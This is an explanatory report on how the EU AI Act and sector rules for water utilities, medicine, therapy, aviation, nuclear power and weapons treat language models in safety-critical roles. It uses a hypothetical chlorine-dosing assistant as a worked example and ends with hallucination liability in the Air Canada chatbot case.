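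Judging the AI against how often the reviewers agree with each other is fairer than holding it to a fixed 95%, because doctors often disagree about good care. But the early figures came from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

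## What the EU AI Act requires and forbids

The EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices and attaches duties to other uses according to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. It does not ban language models from safety-critical work. A language model can be subject to many duties if it is supplied to recommend chlorine doses for a water company, but almost none if it is supplied to draft the company's newsletter.

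The Act became law in 2024, but most of its duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed those duties and narrowed one of the Act's central definitions.

The European Commission also published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

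### Excluded and prohibited uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A targeting system such as Maven would be exempt even if a European army used it. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who developed it, so a defence company that sold its log-reading software to a power station would have to comply.

Article 5 prohibits practices such as harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. On 2 December 2026 the EU added to the list AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. None of these prohibitions depends on how often a system is wrong, so Article 5 would not forbid an assistant that recommended the wrong drug dose every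 day, even though it would be dangerous.

### Regulated products and listed uses

The Act permits high-risk AI systems only under specified duties. A system can be classed as high-risk because of its connection to a regulated product or because the Act lists its use as high-risk.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on lifts, toys, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The European Commission considers that this option does not change how the product is classified.

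The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, but for Section B products they take effect only through the law of the sector concerned. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Aviation was already in Section B. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The new machinery rules must "reflect" those requirements, which is stronger wording, so the aviation rules may end up further from the Act than the machinery rules.

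Medical devices remain in Section A, so their makers will have to meet both the Act and medical device law. This overlap may shrink, as the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit individual duties under the Act because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, whether or not a regulated product is involved. These include the triage of emergency patients, and safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, infrastructure is included because a failure may endanger life and health "at large scale". The draft guidelines exclude the specifically nuclear parts of power stations because other EU law covers them.

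### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property. The amendment kept both alternatives but narrowed the first, so that a part now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

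The Commission's example of a household gas appliance illustrates the two alternatives. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Failure here includes incorrect outputs, so a hallucinated setting can count if the danger is more than theoretical.

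The draft sets a stricter test for infrastructure. The AI must be a system that "directly protects the physical integrity" of the infrastructure, not one that merely informs or supports staff. The test also takes account of any backup that could prevent the harm. The operator's government must have designated it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system falls outside the class if its operator lacks that status.

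The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page do not draw a very clear line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Real-time translation between a transport control centre and drivers | Analysis of traffic flow that does not itself change the signals |
| Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
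| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |

The two systems in the last row could be the same software. The translation example is the most relevant to language models because a translation tool produces only text. A provider therefore can't argue that producing only text puts a system outside the class.

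### Exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it only performs one of four kinds of minor task. The first is a narrow procedural task, such as sorting the water plant's shift notes by pump. The second is improving completed human work, such as correcting the spelling in a finished note. The third is detecting patterns in past decisions, such as flagging doses that departed from the plant's usual practice. The fourth is preparatory work for someone's assessment, such as finding the right page of a manual.

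Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document the decision and register the system. The exceptions do not cover regulated products or systems that profile people.

These exemptions are of little use for the chlorine assistant. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a specific recommendation about a case as too influential to be preparatory. Splitting the assistant into a module that summarises the log and another that converts the summary into a dose would not help the provider, because the Commission would assess the two together.

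Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class either. The Commission reasons that human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so it cannot also be a way to avoid those duties. This rule is sensible because reviewers often accept wrong advice.

### Classifying the chlorine assistant

Suppose the government has designated the water company as a critical entity, and a new version of the assistant sets the pump directly. A wrong dose could make a town's residents ill, so the assistant's failure would endanger health and Article 6(1b) appears to apply. The provider could not avoid this by describing the product as a way to save chemicals, for the same reason that the gas appliance was still covered.

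The version that controls chlorine dosing is very probably high-risk, because the Act's articles carry more legal weight than the draft guidelines or Recital 55, which each give some reason for doubt. Read literally, the guidelines' "physical integrity" test would exclude a chlorine controller, because under-dosed water does not damage pipes or pumps. But it would also exclude most disinfection, which seems an unlikely reading of a law meant to protect health. Recital 55 describes safety components as protecting either the infrastructure or people's health and safety. It also describes them as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function, which fits an alarm better than a dosing system.

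The advisory version is harder to classify. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system warns a grid control centre of a likely outage and staff decide what to do. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. A recommended dose that is too low is different, because the water will be under-dosed if the operator accepts it. The advisory version is therefore probably also high-risk, though a provider could reasonably argue otherwise until the Commission or a court settles the question.

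| Version of the assistant | Likely class at a designated critical entity |
|---|---|
| Finds manual pages and log entries | Not high-risk |
| Recommends a dose | Probably high-risk |
| Sets the pump | Very probably high-risk |
| Sets the pump, but a separate controller can overrule it | Arguable |

The last row follows from the Commission's advice to consider backups. If a conventional controller with its own sensors would correct any dangerous dose, the provider can argue that the assistant's failure would not endanger anyone. That argument is much weaker if the only backup is a limiter that allows 1.5 mg/L on a muddy morning, so companies have a good reason to build an independent safeguard.

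A small plant without critical-entity status could install any of these versions without the system counting as high-risk under Annex III, even though the plant's water could make people just as ill. The Act would then require the plant to do little more than support its staff's knowledge of AI. The amendment also softened that duty, and companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

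### Who counts as the provider

The provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. If the plant buys the assistant from a software company, that company is the provider. If the plant's own engineers build it on a rented language model and put it into service, the plant is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider of someone else's AI system if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a manager at a water company told operators to ask an ordinary chatbot for chlorine doses, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

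The original supplier would then stop being the provider of that system. It would normally have to share documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing. But under the amended text, it does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Many suppliers of general chatbots will presumably specify this, and the plant would then have to demonstrate the chatbot's accuracy without their help.

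The European Commission would disregard a disclaimer if the supplier's examples or marketing promoted high-risk uses. It would also treat a product as high-risk if the supplier presented it as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

A company that supplies only the underlying model must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even when anyone can download them.

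Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). They must document each model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms large enough to affect the whole EU.

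A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, which requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. Doing so may improve how the developer is run, but none of these duties limits how often its model may hallucinate. A developer can meet them all even if its model is unfit to recommend a drug dose.

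### What the duties demand for hallucination

The Act regulates hallucination only indirectly, through general duties on risk and accuracy. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its known and foreseeable risks, and hallucination is a known risk of language models. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an operator asking the chlorine assistant about a different chemical.

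Article 9 also requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then inform and train users. An on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes belongs to the last step, so it cannot replace a calculator that reads the chlorine demand directly, or a check on the dose.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. For the assistant, a suitable threshold would be one wrong dose in 18,250. The Act also largely leaves it to the provider, the company selling the product, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, at least until an authority challenges that judgment.

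Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that affect it. If the assistant is ten times as likely to be wrong when the river is muddy, the instructions should state this. A general benchmark score from the model's developer would not be enough.

Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article sets no minimum share of wrong doses that they must catch. A plant that relies on its operators catching nine in ten therefore still has to measure how many they catch.

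Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life. A supplier could easily undermine that consistency by changing the model without notice. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment of the whole system, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. The assistant's provider would be wise to describe in advance how it will test each new model.

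Article 26 sets out the plant's duties as deployer. The plant must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the assistant, that would mean maintaining the flow meter and keeping the shift log complete. If the plant has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

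It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. At one wrong dose a year, six months of logs would contain an average of 0.5 wrong doses, so a plant that wants to learn from its errors should keep its logs much longer.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. It can't do this well unless plants report the doses their operators rejected, so the contract should require those reports. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

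Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The provider usually has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts as serious only if it involves actual harm or disruption, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider therefore does not have to report a wrong dose that an operator catches, or even five in one year, although five would justify withdrawing the assistant. Aviation has learned a great deal from near misses, so leaving them out of Article 73 seems a real weakness.

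No outside body has to examine the chlorine assistant before the plant uses it, because providers of AI for infrastructure assess their own compliance. Many regulated products, by contrast, need an independent assessor. The amendment also leaves supervision of infrastructure AI to national authorities, even if one company made both the system and the language model inside it. The Commission's AI Office supervises many other systems where one company made both.

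### Accuracy without a number

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum hallucination rate. The Act does not define accuracy either, so a provider might count false statements and ignore omissions. If the provider declared that 99% of doses were right, that would still mean about 182 wrong doses a year at the plant.

A single limit on error rates for all systems would make little sense, because the acceptable rate depends on the task and the safeguards. The lack of an agreed method for measuring error rates is harder to defend, because two providers could report the same percentage and mean different things by it.

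European technical standards are meant to fill this gap. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the texts in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

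The first harmonised standard, which appeared in October 2026, covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. The rest, including those needed for accuracy, were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Until an accuracy standard exists, providers and authorities will have to argue about what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Act requires them to consider the state of the art, which could support either side. A provider might show that no other language model makes fewer dosing errors than its own. An authority could reply that a conventional controller makes fewer still, so the best available language model is not accurate enough. The second argument is more persuasive because the water has to be safe whichever technology the plant uses.

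### Dates and penalties

The amendment gives listed uses and regulated products different starting dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the plant starts using the assistant in November 2027, it could avoid the duties for years. The length of the exemption would depend partly on whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant design change. It probably should, since the model produces every recommendation, but the amended article does not settle the question. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may include those at some publicly run waterworks.

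Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A small software company with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face €30 million. The limits for prohibited practices are €35 million or 7% (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*).

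### Was the EU right to delay and narrow the rules?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, justifies the delay in its recitals on the grounds that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is reasonable, because a provider that built its tests in 2026 might have had to redo them when the accuracy standard arrived, and in some countries it would have had no functioning authority to ask.

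Mills reports that the Commission estimated costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Even that may be too low for a demanding safety target. If an engineer spent one minute marking each of the 55,000 tests that the assistant needs, the work would take about 917 hours and, at €40 an hour, cost nearly €37,000 before any paperwork.

In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. The strongest objection to the delay is that AI systems can cause harm before the standards are ready. Over the extra 16 months, an assistant that was wrong once in 1,000 recommendations would give about 24 wrong doses at a single plant, and the Act would not yet require its provider to declare any error rate. A provider can also count wrong doses and publish the result without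 a European standard.

The exemption for existing systems makes the delay riskier, because it gives companies a reason to install a system before the deadline and then leave its design alone. A shorter delay, or a final date by which every existing infrastructure system had to comply, would have addressed the concern about standards with less risk to the public. The new dates are at least fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

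The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component because it considered the old one too unclear for providers to apply, which meant it could put harmless systems in the high-risk class. A water company that uses AI to schedule its billing staff should not need a risk file for that system, and authorities with few inspectors can do more good by focusing on systems that could hurt someone.

Providers control the description of a system's purpose, so they have an incentive to call a safety function "optimisation". Article 6(1b) largely removes this danger, because a system whose failure would endanger health stays in the high-risk class whatever its provider calls it. The amended Act therefore narrows the class less than it first appears to. The draft guidelines would narrow it much further for infrastructure, through the "physical integrity" test and the condition that the operator be a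 critical entity. The Commission could remove much of the doubt about the chlorine assistant by adding the health of the people who drink the water to the "physical integrity" test in the final version.

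## Rules for particular sectors, and liability for harm

The EU AI Act covers many industries with one law, but most safety rules apply to a single sector, and many are older than language models. A water company, a hospital and an airline therefore face quite different rules on whether they may use a language model. If a model's error still injures someone, liability law determines who pays.

### Industrial plants and utilities

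The joint guidance on operational technology warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but it is only advice. Nine agencies from seven countries released it on 3 December 2025, according to NSA (2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, led the work. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm rather than keeping out hackers.

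The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into layers. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the control system for one process at level 2 and the systems that oversee the whole site at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A language model's false output at those levels can mislead a manager but cannot directly control equipment.

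The agencies' word "typically" describes common practice and does not set a legal boundary. They also list AI recommendations to operators among the possible uses at level 3. The chlorine assistant therefore has a level 3 function, even though it is the type of system typically placed at level 4 or 5. The cautious reading is to treat its recommendations as safety decisions.

A plant that followed the guidance would first ask whether an established technology could do the job, as it often can for chlorine. If the plant still used the assistant, it would send it copies of the readings over a one-way link and give it no route back to the pump. The plant would log every input and output, and return to conventional control whenever the assistant's performance fell below a set threshold. Its contract would require the supplier to report any sign that the assistant can give improper advice.

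The agencies only "encourage" operators to do all this, and a plant that ignores the guidance faces no penalty. After an accident, however, a lawyer for an injured resident could cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

The binding rules for drinking water set limits on the treated water, and these apply whether a person, a formula or a language model chose the chlorine dose. In the United States, federal regulations do not allow the chlorine in water leaving a surface-water plant to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours, and they cap the annual average in the pipes at 4 mg/L. These limits are easy to check, but a plant breaches them only once the chlorine level is already wrong, so they do not stop it from installing a bad assistant.

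### Medicine in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of that exemption. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding, but companies take a risk if they ignore it.

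*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and must advise a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

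Language models have most trouble with the last condition. A model that answers from memory can list reasons, but these are also generated text and may not be why it gave the answer. A tool that shows the relevant passage of a clinical guideline is more likely to meet the condition, since the FDA stresses "well-understood and accepted sources". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) includes software whose recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours, among the examples of software that remains a device. A chatbot that tells an emergency doctor which drug to give next would therefore probably need authorisation, but the same model suggesting a long-term treatment might not.

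The FDA justifies its caution about urgent advice by pointing to automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency cites only one article in support, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but trials have since supported the FDA's concern by showing that wrong advice from language models makes doctors less accurate.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the requirement that exempt software offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it has not defined "clinically appropriate". Covington also notes that the guidance never mentions AI, although the FDA presented it as focused on AI, and that it does not yet address chatbots for patients.

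### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

Official and commercial statements conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses a language model. On 25 June 2026 the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). A spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI.

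The regulator's records suggest how both statements could be true. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum and the rule for adjusting it, and patients report their blood sugar by voice, by text or from a glucose meter. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software then computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model.

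On this account, the FDA cleared a calculator that patients can talk to. UpDoc may later make certain changes without a new application, but only if the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. Tests after such a change must show no incorrect unit conversions. The same division of labour suits the chlorine assistant, and the main remaining risk is again a wrong input. If the software recorded a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, the calculator would give the wrong instruction even though its arithmetic was correct.

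The clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would accept a model that chooses doses itself. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", and the agency compared the product with an older insulin system instead. A device with no comparable predecessor would need a different regulatory route.

### The FDA's plans for generative devices

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November and still planned to develop a policy.

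*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach that grades risk on two scales. The first covers what the software does, rising from giving information to directing an action, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The second covers how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Makers would test a device much as medical schools test doctors, starting with fixed benchmarks and moving on to clinical evidence, for example by running the device silently on real patients' data or having clinicians judge its answers.

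According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the main gaps are that the FDA has not said which generative tools count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The firm adds that the agency took years to issue the main guidance after publishing a similar paper on AI in 2019, so a formal policy may be a long way off. Lenz raises the more basic problem that a manufacturer has to decide what a correct output is before it can set a pass mark, and the discussion paper does not explain how to do that for a device whose outputs vary.

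The paper's most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose a device passes 300 representative test cases without a serious error. By the rule of three, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. If 50,000 patients used it once each before monitoring revealed a problem, as many as 500 could receive a seriously wrong answer. The trade may be worth making for a device that suggests exercises, but for one that adjusts insulin, monitoring would have to detect problems within days. Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through, having seen the agency make similar offers before and then hesitate.

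Many devices will also depend on a model that another company built. The FDA suggests that model developers could file confidential information about their models for device makers to refer to in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the device maker would still have to test the finished product and detect any change to the underlying model. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to go further and make technology companies responsible for how the devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

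### State limits on AI therapy

General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FDA's authority even when people use them for their health, but some US states have passed laws on AI in mental health care. Illinois has the strictest well-known law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

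Nevada passed a law in 2025 that stops companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what their suppliers do with users' data. Both laws refer to artificial intelligence in general, not to language models.

The Illinois law does not depend on error rates, so it would prohibit even a chatbot that never made a mistake. Federal policy, by contrast, is becoming more permissive. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, and MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Exemption from a federal device rule does not by itself make a service legal under a state's therapy law, so a service in the pilot could still be unlawful in Illinois.

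A ban is easy to enforce against a company that advertises therapy but much less effective against ordinary chatbots, which nobody sells as therapists. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. The law may therefore remove the services whose companies are most willing to have them studied, and leave people with chatbots that nobody has tested for mental health use.

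### Medicine in Britain

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device, but that one developed, adapted or advertised for a medical purpose probably was. It added that makers who build on open-source models might struggle to obtain the documents that device standards require, but that this would not excuse them.

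The MHRA applied the same test to AI scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. The document's examples show that the result depends heavily on the product's stated purpose.

| AI scribe | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record | No |
| Offers "insights" with suggested diagnoses | Yes |
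| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The first and fourth rows can describe identical software. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a maker whose sales material implies that the product can diagnose. The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard and expects makers to reduce it by design before they resort to warnings. The guidance is not legally enforceable, but the device regulations it interprets are.

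The Royal College of Physicians disagrees with this line. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it argues that a scribe makes a clinical judgement whenever it selects what is important enough to include in a summary, and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. The evidence on scribes supports the first point, because an omitted allergy can harm a patient however the product is marketed.

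However, Britain probably lost less protection than the objection implies. The health service had previously required scribes to register in Class I, the lowest class of device, which does not need outside certification. The maker of TORTUS, a scribe in the regulator's testing programme, had itself declared the product Class I, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The larger loss is the duty to monitor the product after release, which applies only to devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* leaves hospitals to check what their chosen product can do and whether it has the right certificate.

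Participants in the same workshop, whose views are not MHRA policy, thought that a model's wording could also decide the matter. They thought "You may have this disease" was not medical advice but "You have this disease" was. Unlike a printed leaflet, a language model may produce either sentence on different days, so its maker would need to test how often it writes the second. The MHRA also reports in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* that users may scrutinise a system less as they get used to its being right, so it warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard.

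The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended larger changes on 10 September, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. It wants new models to start under close supervision, with wider use permitted as their record supports it. It also wants continuous monitoring, public information on the safety of each device and stronger powers for the regulator. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the proposals. None of them is law, and the government has promised a formal response.

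### Aviation

Aviation authorities do not forbid language models in aircraft, but they have no established method for approving one in a safety-critical role. The general certification rules, including the limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, apply to any equipment. Engineers show that ordinary software is fit for such a role by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement and testing it, but they cannot trace a language model's weights in this way.

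The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone furthest in writing methods for machine learning. Its concept paper of March 2024 divides AI into three levels. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The paper covers levels 1 and 2. EASA followed it in November 2025 with a first formal proposal for AI standards. This work is separate from the AI Act's amended instructions on aviation.

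EASA built these methods around models that learn from a defined set of data for a defined task, such as recognising a runway in a camera image. The developer must state the conditions in which the system will work and show that the training data represent them. For a runway detector, these might be altitude, weather and time of day. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of conditions, and an airline that wants to use one usually has no access to its training data. A much narrower model trained and tested for one fixed set of phrases might meet the requirements, but it would lack most of the abilities that make language models attractive.

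The US aviation regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. The FAA proposes to gain experience with low-risk uses first. The roadmap creates no requirements and does not give manufacturers a procedure for certifying a chatbot.

An aircraft mechanic can ask a language model where to find a procedure, because a search tool used only in the hangar does not need certification. But US regulations require mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or others that the FAA accepts. A mechanic who tightened a bolt to a torque value invented by the model would break that rule, however convincing the answer was. In effect, someone has to check the model's answers against the source.

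### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators likewise rely on rules that apply to any technology. An American plant needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to change its equipment or procedures unless the change passes a series of tests. One test is that the change must not make an accident more than minimally more likely. A tool that searches documents, like the one at Diablo Canyon, can pass. Putting a language model into the system that shuts down the reactor would require the commission's approval, and that system must also keep working after any single failure.

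British law lets operators choose their technology but requires them to show that they have reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. For computer-based safety systems, inspectors expect evidence of high-quality development and an independent examination of the finished product. A plant would struggle to provide either for a model it rents from another company.

In September 2024 the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI, which suggest judging a system by how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts, much as the FDA now proposes for medicine. The principles are not binding and contain no method specific to generative models. In practice, language models can help with paperwork, but existing rules, which don't mention them, keep them away from the reactor.

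### Weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive binds the department but is not a statute, so the defence secretary can change it. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that testing be realistic, and that senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons. It does not ban such weapons or mention language models.

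It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This leaves an important gap because it excludes a language model that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer has ten seconds to decide and accepts every recommendation. If a person made the final decision at Minab, as Petraeus believes, the special approval process would not have applied to the software involved.

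Procurement policy has meanwhile moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. Under such terms, a supplier could not use its contract to prevent an unreliable model from being used in targeting. The law of war still binds every military. It requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions to verify a target. A commander who relied on a summary known to contain invented facts would struggle to meet that duty.

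Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. The draft text under negotiation would regulate autonomous weapons and prohibit those that cannot comply with the law of war. In November 2025, a UN committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution encouraging the talks; the United States and Russia voted against it. The negotiators' mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force today. Any new protocol to the conventional weapons treaty would take effect six months after 20 states accept it, and would bind only states that accept it.

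The largest powers have reached some agreement only on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification.

| Sector | Main rule | Binding? | Names language models? | Effect | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | Joint guidance | No | Yes | Advises against safety decisions | Published December 2025 |
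| US medicine | Device law | Yes | No | Requires authorisation unless exempt | Policy on generative AI in preparation, November 2026 |
| British medicine | Device regulations | Yes | Only in guidance | Regulates products with a medical purpose | Reform proposed September 2026 |
| Therapy in Illinois | State law | Yes | No, AI in general | Bans therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 |
| Aviation | Certification rules | Yes | No | Requires proof of safety | EASA proposal, November 2025 |
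| Nuclear power | Licensing rules | Yes | No | Requires proof of safety | Joint principles, September 2024 |
| US weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | No | Requires human judgement over force | New contract terms ordered January 2026 |

### When false text costs money or reputation

Most court decisions on hallucination concern lost money or damaged reputations, and they are a poor guide to what would happen after a physical injury. In the best-known contract dispute, Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because a company is responsible for what appears on its own website, and it ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

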